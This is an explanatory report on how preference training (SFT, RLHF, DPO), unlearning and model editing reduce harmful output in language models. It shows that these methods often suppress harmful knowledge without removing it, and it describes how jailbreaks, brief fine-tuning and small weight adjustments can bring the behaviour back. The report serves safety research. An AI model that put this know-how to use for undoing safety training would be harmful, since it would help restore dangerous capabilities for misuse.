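# Preference Training and Model Editing as Defences Against Harmful Output in Language Models

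## How a language model produces harmful text, and what a defence can change

A language model is a computer program that calculates how probable each possible next word is, given the words so far. A chatbot writes its answer by choosing a next word, adding it to the text and predicting again. The same process produces cake recipes and instructions for crimes. Developers can change the model itself in two ways to prevent harmful answers. Preference training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until refusals become more probable than harmful answers. Model editing makes a small change to chosen weights, meant to alter one fact or behaviour and leave the rest alone. A related method, unlearning, is further training meant to make a model lose a whole body of knowledge. Much of the research concerns whether these methods remove the harmful material from the model or only make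 it unlikely to appear.

### From scores to an answer

A language model reads and produces text as tokens, each of which is a word or part of one. English tokens mostly match words, but *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example of a 12-word German sentence that breaks into 27 tokens. The model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials.

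P(i) = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

Here uᵢ is the logit of token i. The output is the next-token distribution, the probability of every possible next token given the text so far. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the logits of "all", "the", "your" and "that" are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, and softmax converts them to probabilities of .44, .33, .15 and .08, respectively.

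Because the probabilities must sum to one, lowering one token's probability always raises that of others, which may not be the ones a developer would have picked. Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all four leaves the probabilities unchanged. This property matters a good deal for unlearning.

A whole answer is a chain of these predictions, so its probability is a product, with each factor conditional on the tokens before it:

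P(answer | request) = P(y₁ | request) × P(y₂ | request, y₁) × …

Suppose a base model, which has had pretraining but no safety training, receives a request it ought to refuse. Its first token can only be "Sure", with probability 0.60, or "Sorry", with probability 0.40, and "thing" follows "Sure" with probability 0.90. The probability of the answer "Sure thing" is then 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54. Now suppose safety training produces an aligned model in which "Sure" has probability 0.02 and "Sorry" has probability 0.98, but the probabilities of everything after "Sure" are unchanged. The probability of "Sure thing" falls to 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.018, a thirtieth of what it was. Researchers call safety training that works mainly on the first few tokens shallow alignment.

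To put a number on how far two distributions differ, they use the KL divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ P(i) × ln(P(i) / Q(i))

The KL divergence is zero when P and Q are equal. With the aligned model as P and the base model as Q, the first token of the invented case gives 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.40) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.60), or about 0.81. At the second token, after "Sure", the two models agree and the divergence is zero. Swapping the models changes the first token's value to 1.68, so a KL figure means little unless the order is known. KL divergence can also be used to limit how much a model changes during training. *EVA* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a method that edits refusals into a model, adds a KL penalty so that answers to harmless requests change as little as possible.

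A decoding method chooses each token from the model's distribution. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which gives one fixed answer per request. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so answers vary. Jurafsky and Martin note that greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive, and that practitioners usually sample with a temperature, a number they divide the logits by before applying softmax. In the four-word example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from .44 to .59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to .95, which is nearly greedy. A temperature of 10 makes the four words almost equally likely.

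The decoding method can change the result when testing a defence. The aligned model above refuses every time under greedy decoding, but under plain sampling it produces "Sure thing" about once in 55 attempts. A tester who draws 64 samples has a 69 percent chance of seeing that answer at least once.

### Where the harmful material comes from

During pretraining, developers run enormous amounts of text through the model, most of it from the web, and adjust its weights to raise the probability of the correct next token at each position. This objective does not distinguish welcome knowledge from unwelcome. In two examples from Jurafsky and Martin, the same training teaches a model who wrote *A Room of One's Own* and teaches it to expect "he" after "the professor said that". Developers filter the text, with mixed results. Toxicity classifiers often flag harmless writing in minority dialects, and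 models that never saw toxic text are worse at recognising it.

The most direct evidence that pretraining text is the source of a model's harmful knowledge comes from removing some of that text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on unfiltered data. For others, they first filtered out documents containing terms linked to dual-use biology, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. The filtered models scored low on a knowledge test used as a proxy for bioweapons risk and showed no loss of general ability. They could still use such information when someone supplied it in the prompt, so they lacked the stored knowledge but not the ability to apply it.

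Wang and colleagues attribute harmful output less to harmful knowledge than to the internal activity that a request sets off. On their account, a jailbreak, meaning a prompt written to get around safety training, shifts that activity into the region where harmless requests normally fall, so the model complies as it would with one of those. The two accounts can be reconciled, because some kinds of harmful output depend on knowledge more than others. Detailed technical instructions need knowledge that the model must have acquired, whereas an insulting letter needs little beyond fluent English. But the accounts lead to different defences, since a defence can stop the model from complying with harmful requests without removing the knowledge.

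### Inside a layer

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of 12 to 96 or more near-identical blocks. Each token enters as a vector, a list of numbers, which passes up through the stack. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds the result of its computation back in. The stream does no processing, and whatever one layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it. At the top, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector into logits.

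Each block has two working parts. One is attention, which moves information between tokens by computing a weighted sum over the current and earlier positions, with the largest weights on the positions most relevant to the current one. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", where the position of "it" draws mostly on "chicken" and "road" because the pronoun could still refer to either.

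The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward layer) works on one position at a time. Model editing usually aims here, because of a reading that Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, put forward. MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, and with small terms left out each computes

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

where x is the incoming vector and f is a simple non-linear function. Each row of K is a key, and the product x · Kᵀ measures how strongly the input matches every key. Each row of V is a value, and the layer outputs the sum of the values weighted by those matches. Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and had graduate students read the 25 training passages that triggered each key most strongly. The students found at least one recognisable pattern for every key. In lower layers it was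 often a shared last word, in upper layers a topic such as television shows.

The values were harder to interpret. For each value, the test was whether its top-ranked next token matched the one that followed the passage that most strongly activated its key. In the upper layers, this happened only up to 3.5 percent of the time, though that is thousands of times better than chance (0.0004 percent). Predictions also combined many memories. A typical input activated hundreds per layer, and in at least 68 percent of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every memory in it. "Memory" is therefore a fair name for the mechanism, but a misleading one if it suggests that each memory holds a single fact. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in their survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, give this entanglement as a main reason why unlearning is hard, because a change aimed at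 one fact can disturb others that share its weights.

Newer models use a gate to compute the key, but they still multiply the key by a matrix to get the value. Wang and colleagues build on this last step. Because it is linear, an editor can solve an equation for the weight change that sends a chosen key to a different value.

### Three places to intervene

A defence can change the text around the model, through safety instructions in the prompt or filters on inputs and outputs. It can train the model on preferences, using RLHF, DPO or a related method, or it can edit the weights directly. In *WALKSAFE*, which introduces a training method, Pan, Tian and colleagues divide defences in nearly the same way and criticise every kind: attackers can disable prompt templates, edits tend to cover one type of attack and miss the next, and safety-trained models often refuse a whole request over any trace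 of risk. Wang and colleagues, who introduce an editing method, object instead that fine-tuning is expensive and that external filters slow the system down. Papers in this literature usually list the limitations of existing defences to make the case for a new one, and it helps to read the lists with that in mind.

A filter protects only the service that runs it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model without the filter, but every copy includes the changes the developer made to the weights. Preference training and model editing both change the weights, and the rest of this report covers them. Anyone can also train the published weights further, which could undo a shallow change, so it matters how deep the change is.

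### Suppression and removal

Suppression makes an output improbable but leaves whatever produces it in the weights. Removal changes the weights so that nobody can recover the output from them without teaching it to the model again. Shankar and colleagues add a grade between the two, in which the internal traces are weaker but still present. For removal, they require the model to behave like one trained from scratch without the material, and none of the methods they reviewed meets that standard. *SoK* (2025), another survey of unlearning, sorts methods by what their designers intend, and counts gradient ascent, which trains the model to assign lower probability to the unwanted text, as aimed at removal. Shankar and colleagues look at what such training achieves and class most of it as suppression.

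Three measurements help to tell which has happened. The one that needs the least compute estimates output probabilities, either by computing how likely the unwanted answer is or by sampling many times and counting. A single answer is not enough. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested a method called negative preference optimization (NPO) on a model that had learned a set of news articles. The model's score for reproducing the articles word for word fell from 56.3 to 0.3 out of 100, but a measure of leakage over 64 sampled answers fell only from 96.4 to 90.9.

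Even if a model's output revealed nothing about a fact, that would not prove the fact had been removed. Suppose the vector at the top of the residual stream carries the fact along some direction, and the unembedding turns movement in that direction into an equal shift of every logit. Softmax cancels the shift, so the fact is fully present in the vector but has no effect on the next-token distribution. Reisizadeh and colleagues proved that leakage at the output can be zero in this way while the amount of information inside the model is arbitrarily large.

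The proof shows only that this can happen, so the second measurement uses internal activations to test whether it does. The same researchers trained a small decoder, called a probe, on each layer of the unlearned models, using 80 percent of the questions for training and the other 20 percent for testing. When asked what year a certain party took place, the model treated with NPO answered 2004, but the probe at layer 28 produced the correct answer, 2005. Across three benchmarks, the probes recovered substantial material that the models no longer output. Because a probe is itself a trained model, some of what it produces may come from its own training; testing on held-out questions reduces that risk but doesn't eliminate it. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) restored internal features to see whether the information came back, and likewise found that most approximate unlearning methods only suppress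 it.

The third measurement is how quickly the behaviour returns under further training. After brief fine-tuning on a small part of the forgotten articles, the NPO model's word-for-word score rose from 0.3 to 41.5. This increase may overstate how much the model recovered, because the fine-tuning text came from the forgotten set and the model learned some of it anew. Two other methods in the same comparison ended at 73.2 and 78.9, above the original model's 56.3, which recovery alone can't explain.

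The test needs a comparison with a model that never had the knowledge, such as the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of training on the missing subject, whereas most earlier safeguards added after pretraining failed within a few dozen steps. If a behaviour returns after so little training, it was almost certainly still in the weights.

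Slow relearning is harder to interpret. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the pretraining data and also trained the model throughout pretraining to predict such text badly. At one billion parameters, this model needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model trained with filtering alone. Both models had the same text filtered out, so the extra delay measures resistance to learning rather than a difference in what they knew.

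## How preference training makes harmful answers less likely

Preference training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a developer trains the model on example answers that people wrote. The developer then collects judgements of which of two answers is better and trains the model on them, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or direct preference optimization (DPO). All of these methods move probability from some answers to others. For RLHF, a short derivation shows that a harmful answer keeps some probability even when the training succeeds perfectly. Researchers who compared a model's weights before and after DPO found that the weights that produced toxic text were still there.

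### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, on far less text. For a request x and a demonstrated answer y, the loss is

L_SFT = − Σₜ ln P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is the t-th token of the answer. The loss is low when the model gives every token of the demonstration a high probability. Training lowers it by gradient descent, which moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss.

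The earlier base model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.60 and "Sorry" 0.40. If the demonstration starts with "Sorry", the loss on that token is −ln 0.40, or 0.92. The gradient pushes the logit of "Sorry" up in proportion to 1 − 0.40 and pushes every other logit down in proportion to that token's probability, which is 0.60 for "Sure". Once the probability of "Sure" has fallen to 0.02, the push on its logit is proportional to only 0.02. SFT therefore acts strongly on a harmful opening while it is common, but hardly at all once it is rare. Because no demonstration contains "Sure", the model also gets no direct training on what should come after it.

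*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI applied SFT and then RLHF to GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. About 40 contractors took part, and the SFT data contained about 13,000 prompts. By the usual measure, the model started to overfit after one pass through the data, but human raters preferred its answers after further passes, and the developers ran 16 in total.

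### The reward model

Demonstrations are expensive, and people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. RLHF uses such comparisons to train a reward model, a language model whose last layer outputs a single score r(x, y) for an answer y to a request x. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of a person preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores:

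P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here y_w is the answer the person chose and y_l the one they rejected. The training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

L_RM = −ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

If a refusal scores +1 and a harmful answer −1, the difference is 2, and the model predicts that people choose the refusal 88 percent of the time. Adding 5 to both scores doesn't change this prediction, so a reward is meaningful only in comparison with another reward for the same request.

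For InstructGPT, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. They agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. When a user requested something potentially harmful, the researchers asked for helpfulness to the user to come first during training, and for truthfulness and harmlessness to come first only in the final evaluations. Such instructions affect how well RLHF works as a defence. If labellers rank compliance with a harmful request above refusal, the reward model will score compliance higher, and reinforcement learning will then make the harmful answer more likely.

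### Optimising with a KL penalty

In the second stage, the developer trains the language model to produce answers that score well without moving too far from where it started. The objective to maximise, averaged over the training requests, is

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(P‖P_ref)

The expectation is over answers the model itself generates. P_ref is a frozen reference model, normally a copy of the SFT model, and β sets the penalty per unit of divergence. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO). The model generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and PPO adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable, applying the KL penalty at each token. The objective does not specify where in the answer the probabilities should change, and measurements show most of the change in the first few tokens.

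*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is reliable only on text like its training data, and without a penalty the language model can end up producing only a few high-scoring answers. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports runs with a penalty weight β of 0.05, reduced to 0.0325 for larger reward models, which are harder to exploit. These values mean little by themselves, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving β.

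### Why no answer reaches zero

The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues derive in an appendix. For a single request, it reads

J(P) = Σ_y P(y) × [r(y) − β ln(P(y) / P_ref(y))]

Now define a new distribution P*, with Z as the constant that makes its probabilities sum to one:

P*(y) = P_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ_y P_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of P*:

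r(y) = β ln(P*(y) / P_ref(y)) + β ln Z

Putting this into J(P), the P_ref terms cancel and leave

J(P) = β ln Z − β × KL(P‖P*)

Z does not depend on P, so training can only affect the second term. The KL divergence in that term is never negative and is zero when P equals P*, so P* is the best possible P. Under P*, each answer's probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β).

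Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer with probability 0.6 and a refusal with probability 0.4, their rewards are −1 and +1, and β is 0.5. The harmful answer gets a weight of 0.6 × exp(−2) = 0.081 and the refusal 0.4 × exp(2) = 2.956. Dividing each weight by their sum gives a probability of 2.7 percent for the harmful answer and 97.3 percent for the refusal. A few dozen samples would therefore probably still include the harmful answer.

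More training would not remove the remaining 2.7 percent, because it is part of the optimum of the objective. A model that always refused would raise the average reward from 0.947 to 1, a gain of 0.053. But its KL divergence from the reference would also rise, from 0.78 to 0.92, which at β = 0.5 increases the penalty by 0.067, more than the gain in reward.

The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so no answer with a positive reference probability can end at zero. Softmax gives every token a positive probability, so this applies to every answer the model could write. Whether the remaining probability matters in practice depends on the gap between the rewards relative to β. With the same rewards and β = 0.05, the harmful answer would keep a probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸, which is too small to observe. If the gap were 0.1 instead of 2, the harmful answer would keep 17 percent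 at the same β. The danger is therefore greatest on requests where the reward model does not score harmful answers much lower than harmless ones.

The formula also preserves the relative probabilities of equally rewarded answers. If the harmful 0.6 consisted of a vague answer at 0.5 and a precise one at 0.1, each with reward −1, both would shrink by a factor of 22 and the vague one would still be five times as likely. At the optimum, a user who gets past the refusal therefore sees the harmful answers in the same proportions as before.

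The derivation describes an ideal case in which P can be any distribution, chosen separately for each request. A real model uses the same weights for all requests, and its training stops before it reaches the optimum. For requests unlike those in the training set, the objective does not determine the model's answers, which depend instead on how the training generalises.

### DPO

DPO gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the rearranged equation above, which expresses any reward through the model that would be optimal for it. In the Bradley–Terry formula only the difference between two rewards counts, and the awkward term β ln Z is the same for both answers, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that needs only the probabilities of the two answers under the model and the reference:

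L_DPO = −ln σ( β ln(P(y_w)/P_ref(y_w)) − β ln(P(y_l)/P_ref(y_l)) )

A developer can minimise this loss on a fixed set of pairs, without having the model write new answers during training. At the start, P equals P_ref, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. At the optimum of the worked example, the refusal's logarithm is 0.89 and the harmful answer's is −3.11. Their difference, multiplied by β, is 2, which is the reward gap that the RLHF version started from.

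The gradient shows what a training step does:

∇L_DPO = −β × σ(r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w)) × [∇ ln P(y_w) − ∇ ln P(y_l)]

where r̂(y) stands for β ln(P(y)/P_ref(y)), the reward implied by how far the answer's probability has moved. The bracket pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected one down. The factor in front of it is largest on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues left that factor out, the model could degenerate.

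The equivalence with RLHF relies on people disagreeing some of the time, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. This assumption can fail for safety data. If the refusal wins in every pair, no finite reward gap fits the data, and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. The harmful answer's probability then depends mostly on when the developer stops training, although softmax keeps it above zero.

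### How a wider margin can raise the harmful answer

DPO's loss depends only on the margin between the two answers. It falls if the refusal becomes more likely and the harmful answer less likely, but it also falls if both become more likely and the refusal gains more. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out when each outcome happens. Let g_w be the gradient of ln P(y_w), a list of how strongly each weight affects the chosen answer, and let g_l be the same for the rejected answer. To a first approximation, one step of DPO changes the two log-probabilities by

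Δ ln P(y_w) ≈ C × (‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l)

Δ ln P(y_l) ≈ C × (g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖²)

where C is a positive constant and ‖g‖² is the squared length of a gradient. The dot product g_w·g_l measures how far the two answers depend on the same weights in the same way. It appears in both lines, so neither answer moves independently of the other, and Yuan and colleagues call this gradient entanglement. Some invented numbers show the possible results:

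| ‖g_w‖² | ‖g_l‖² | g_w·g_l | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1 | rises by 3C | falls by 3C |
| 1 | 4 | 1.5 | falls by 0.5C | falls by 2.5C |
| 4 | 1 | 1.5 | rises by 2.5C | rises by 0.5C |

The margin widens in every row, so the loss falls even in the last row, where training has made the harmful answer more likely.

The dot product of the two answers' gradients grows as the answers share more tokens. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short statements. Training made the chosen answer more likely when the answers were the single words "Positive" and "Negative". When the same phrase followed both words, training made the chosen answer less likely, and its probability fell further with a longer phrase. The gradients pointed in opposing directions at the one word that differed and in nearly the same direction at some of the identical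 words.

In larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, DPO on a dataset of summaries lowered the probability of both the preferred and the rejected answers, but the rejected answer's probability fell faster. This seems to be the more common pattern, since the rejected answer often has the larger gradient. The researchers also show a run in which both probabilities rose. It is unclear how often this happens in safety training, because their evidence for it comes from summaries, and a refusal shares fewer words with a harmful answer than two summaries of the same text share with each other.

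A fall in the probability of both answers can also do damage, because other answers become more likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, trained models with DPO on single prompts with one-word answers. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. The difference between the unembedding vectors for "No" and "Never" contains little of their shared negative meaning. DPO moves the model's internal state along that difference, which raises the probability of other words whose vectors lie in that direction.

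Razin and colleagues trained two models with DPO for the sole purpose of making them refuse unsafe prompts, but the training made them refuse less often. For each unsafe prompt in a benchmark, the researchers had the model write two answers, and marked a refusal as better than a harmful answer. The models already refused most of the time, so in over 70 percent of pairs both answers were refusals, and the researchers used a separate reward model to choose the preferred one. Training on these pairs cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4 to 33.4 percent, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5 to 54.8 percent.

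Razin and colleagues then scored each pair by how similar its two answers were in the model's internal representation. Training on only the 5 percent of pairs with the least similar answers prevented the drop. Keeping up to 15 percent worked about as well, but beyond that refusals fell again. Adding an SFT term that directly rewards the chosen answer also prevented the drop, though it raised refusals less than filtering did. According to Yuan and colleagues' analysis, such a term also makes it easier for the chosen answer's probability to rise and harder for the rejected answer's to fall. *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) instead restricts how training can change the model's hidden states, and reports that this avoids excessive falls in the probability of both answers while ranking pairs as accurately as DPO.

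The two analyses give conflicting results for one-word answers. Yuan and colleagues prove that training raises the probability of the chosen word, whereas Razin and colleagues saw it fall in experiments, even when the choice was between "Yes" and "No". The proof assumes that only the last layer is trained and the model's hidden states stay fixed. Real DPO changes both, so the experiments probably better reflect what happens in practice.

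RLHF is less exposed to the problem. Its reward model also trains on a margin, but if the scores of both answers to a request rise by the same amount, the optimum of the next stage does not change, because it depends only on the difference between the scores.

### Toxic vectors after DPO

The loss functions describe how training changes a model's output. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) examines the changes inside the model by comparing GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, before and after DPO made it less toxic.

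The researchers first trained a linear probe on the model's last layer to tell toxic from harmless text, using about 560,000 online comments. The probe was right 94 percent of the time, and its weights give a direction for toxicity in the residual stream. They then looked for the MLP value vectors closest to that direction. Many of these vectors promoted swear words and insults when converted into tokens. Subtracting one such vector from the residual stream lowered the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305, which is good evidence that these vectors help cause toxic text.

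Training the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations of Wikipedia sentences then lowered its toxicity score to 0.208, and the model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Yet the weights barely changed. For every set of weights, including the toxic value vectors, the cosine similarity between the versions before and after DPO was above 0.99, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way.

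After DPO, the prompts activated those vectors less strongly because the residual stream had shifted slightly in a consistent direction and matched their keys less well. Lee and colleagues traced this shift to tiny changes in many value vectors in earlier layers. Each change was negligible on its own, but together they moved the residual stream away from the regions that triggered toxic text.

High cosine similarity is weak evidence by itself, since fine-tuning normally takes small steps and a small change in the right place can have a large effect. A reversal test shows more convincingly that DPO suppressed the toxic behaviour rather than removing it. Lee and colleagues brought the toxicity score back to 0.458, about its level before DPO, by adjusting a few of the model's internal weights without any training on toxic text.

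*MetaSteer* (2026) partially explains the consistent direction. The gap between the log-probabilities of two tokens is a linear function of the final hidden state, so for a given pair of tokens, one direction widens the gap fastest. If the model behaves roughly linearly near its starting point, DPO amounts to adding an almost fixed vector to the hidden state. But other pairs of tokens have other directions, and the algebra does not guarantee that these are similar. They were similar in GPT-2, perhaps partly because every training pair contrasted toxic text with harmless text.

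### A wider look at the neurons

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, argue that the toxic-vector account is incomplete. Lee also co-wrote this later paper, so it partly corrects his own work. The study covers GPT-2 medium and three larger models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, and uses the same prompts and kind of training pairs.

The main test was activation patching. The researchers took the model from before DPO and set the activations of a chosen set of neurons to their average values after DPO, leaving everything else unchanged. A neuron here is one key with its value vector. If DPO works by lowering the activations of the toxic neurons, patching only those neurons should reduce toxicity about as much as DPO does.

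Patching the 256 neurons closest to the toxicity direction reproduced only 24 percent of DPO's effect in GPT-2, the model that Lee and colleagues had studied. It reproduced 16.5 percent in Mistral, 3 percent in Llama and 2.5 percent in Gemma. In all four models, most of the reduction in toxicity therefore came from outside these neurons.

To find the rest, Yang and colleagues calculated how much each neuron's output along the toxicity direction changed during DPO. Between 52 and 58 percent of neurons pushed less in the toxic direction after DPO, and the others pushed more. The fall in toxicity is the total decrease minus the total increase, both of which are large. The researchers sorted the neurons that reduced toxicity into four groups, by whether the neuron's value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before DPO. Activations fell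 in neurons pointing towards toxicity and rose in those pointing away from it. The toxic neurons in the earlier account all belong to one group, the neurons that point towards toxicity and had positive activations before DPO.

The activation functions in these models let a neuron that is nearly off pass on a small negative value. Such neurons make up about half the total in the three larger models and 87 percent in GPT-2. Each contributes very little, but these negative activations matter because there are tens of thousands of them.

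| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | Patching 256 toxic neurons | Patching all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

Patching all four groups matched or beat DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral and came close in the other two models. It can beat DPO because it leaves out the neurons that DPO pushed in the wrong direction. Patching did reduce text quality somewhat. Llama's score for word overlap with real Wikipedia text fell from 0.225 to 0.207, compared with 0.221 after DPO.

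Together, the four groups contain more than half of all the MLP neurons, and the researchers chose them by looking at which neurons had shifted in the helpful direction. Their success is therefore better evidence that DPO's effect is spread across many neurons than that the groups are natural parts of the model. The grouping also depends on treating toxicity as a single direction. When Yang and colleagues tried three directions in GPT-2, many neurons pointed towards toxicity on one and away from it on another, and the groups were no longer consistent.

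The earlier finding that matters most for defence still holds: DPO leaves the toxic value vectors in place. In all four models, the cosine similarity between the value vectors before and after DPO was 0.99. Yang and colleagues infer that a small disturbance almost anywhere in the network might bring the harmful behaviour back, but they did not test this. Both studies concern toxic language, so they do not show directly what DPO does to other harmful content, such as a model's knowledge of dangerous chemistry. However, a method that leaves swear words in the weights seems unlikely to erase that knowledge.

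### Whether the change sits in a few layers

If preference training changed only a small part of the network, developers could inspect or reinforce that part. *Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) reports a result close to this for Llama-3.2-1B. Using 80 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, Chaudhury copied the instruction-tuned model's activations into the base model one layer at a time and measured how much more strongly it then favoured the preferred answers. The effect was strongest in the middle of the 16-layer network. A regression designed to select few layers gave only layer 8 a non-zero coefficient. Copying only the four main components of the activations preserved nearly the whole effect.

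There are several reasons to be careful with this result. It comes from one small pair of models and 80 examples. The paper describes the tuned model as a product of supervised fine-tuning but labels it DPO in the figures. The comparison covers all the changes between the two releases, including learning to follow instructions. The coefficient for layer 8 is negative (−0.18), so a larger difference between the models at that layer went with a smaller gain. This is odd for the layer that supposedly carries the benefit. The paper also gives the share of variance in the four components as about 15 percent in the text but 0.986 in a table. If the higher figure is right, copying four components is almost the same as copying all of them, and gives little evidence of how compact the change is.

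A more basic problem with the method is that copying a layer's activations copies the residual stream at that point, which includes the contributions of every earlier layer. A peak at layer 8 may therefore reflect the accumulated effects of many small changes rather than a change to layer 8 in particular.

Evidence from larger models suggests that preference training does not confine its weight changes to one part of the network. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after preference training or other reinforcement learning. DPO left 81.4 percent of the weights unchanged in an 8-billion-parameter model and 95.2 percent in a 70-billion-parameter one, counting any change of at most 0.00001 as none. SFT left only 6 to 15 percent unchanged. But the weights that DPO changed were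 spread about evenly across nearly all the layers. In the 8B model, the matrices of changes had on average 99.8 percent of the maximum possible rank, so the changes were not confined to a few directions either.

These results can be compatible with a narrow effect on activations, since scattered changes to weights can add up to a shift in one direction, as they did in GPT-2. But they are evidence that safety training isn't confined to one layer's weights.

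Tiny changes to weights classed as "unchanged" can still matter when there are many of them. In the GPT-2 experiment, the average change was also below 0.00001, yet the model's toxicity fell by more than half. Mukherjee and colleagues checked for this by repeating a DPO run with the "unchanged" weights frozen. The resulting model performed as well or better on every test, and its weights all matched those of the full run to within 0.0001. The tiny changes seem to have contributed very little, at least in that run.

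They also tested whether the KL penalty explained why the changes were so small, as both toxicity studies had suggested. The penalty had little effect on how many weights changed. SimPO, a relative of DPO without this penalty, left 86.5 percent of an 8B model's weights unchanged. The similarity between the training answers and those the model already tended to write mattered more, because raising the probability of an already likely answer takes only a small adjustment. Developers often create this similarity on purpose by running SFT on the same data before DPO.

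## How model editing overwrites a stored fact, and whether the old one survives

DPO made GPT-2 less toxic while leaving its toxic value vectors almost unchanged. Model editing is meant to change the stored content itself. It alters the weights that a model uses to recall one fact, so that the same question gets a different answer. The two best-known methods, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) and MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer), treat an MLP layer as a memory that maps keys to values, and they calculate the weight change with a formula. Both score very well on the usual tests, but those tests measure only the model's answers. Researchers who searched edited models for the old fact have often recovered it.

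Both methods represent a fact as a subject, a relation and an object (for example, the Space Needle, its location and Seattle). An edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object, for example changing Seattle to Paris.

### Finding the layers that matter

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a method they call causal tracing to look for where GPT-2 XL recalls such facts. They run the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, they record all the internal activations. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, which usually stops the model from giving the right answer. The third run repeats the second but restores one recorded activation, at one layer and one token. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that activation carried much of the information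 needed to produce the answer.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring just the layer 15 state at the last token of the subject's name brought back 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring an MLP output brought back up to 6.6 points, and restoring an attention output only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model finishes processing its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

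ROME edits one of these layers, by default layer 6 in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8 in the same model. The tracing results are a good reason to edit there, but they do not show that the fact is stored only there, because a restored state includes whatever the earlier layers contributed to it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) also reports surprising differences between what tracing locates and how editing behaves.

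### Computing a key and a value

In the earlier account of MLP memory, each neuron had its own key. In editing research, "key" means the whole list of activations that the neurons pass to the layer's second matrix, W. Multiplying W by this key gives the layer's output, called the value. To get a key for the Space Needle, the editor puts various short random texts before the name, runs the model on each, and averages the activations at the name's last token. The averaging keeps the key from depending on any one context.

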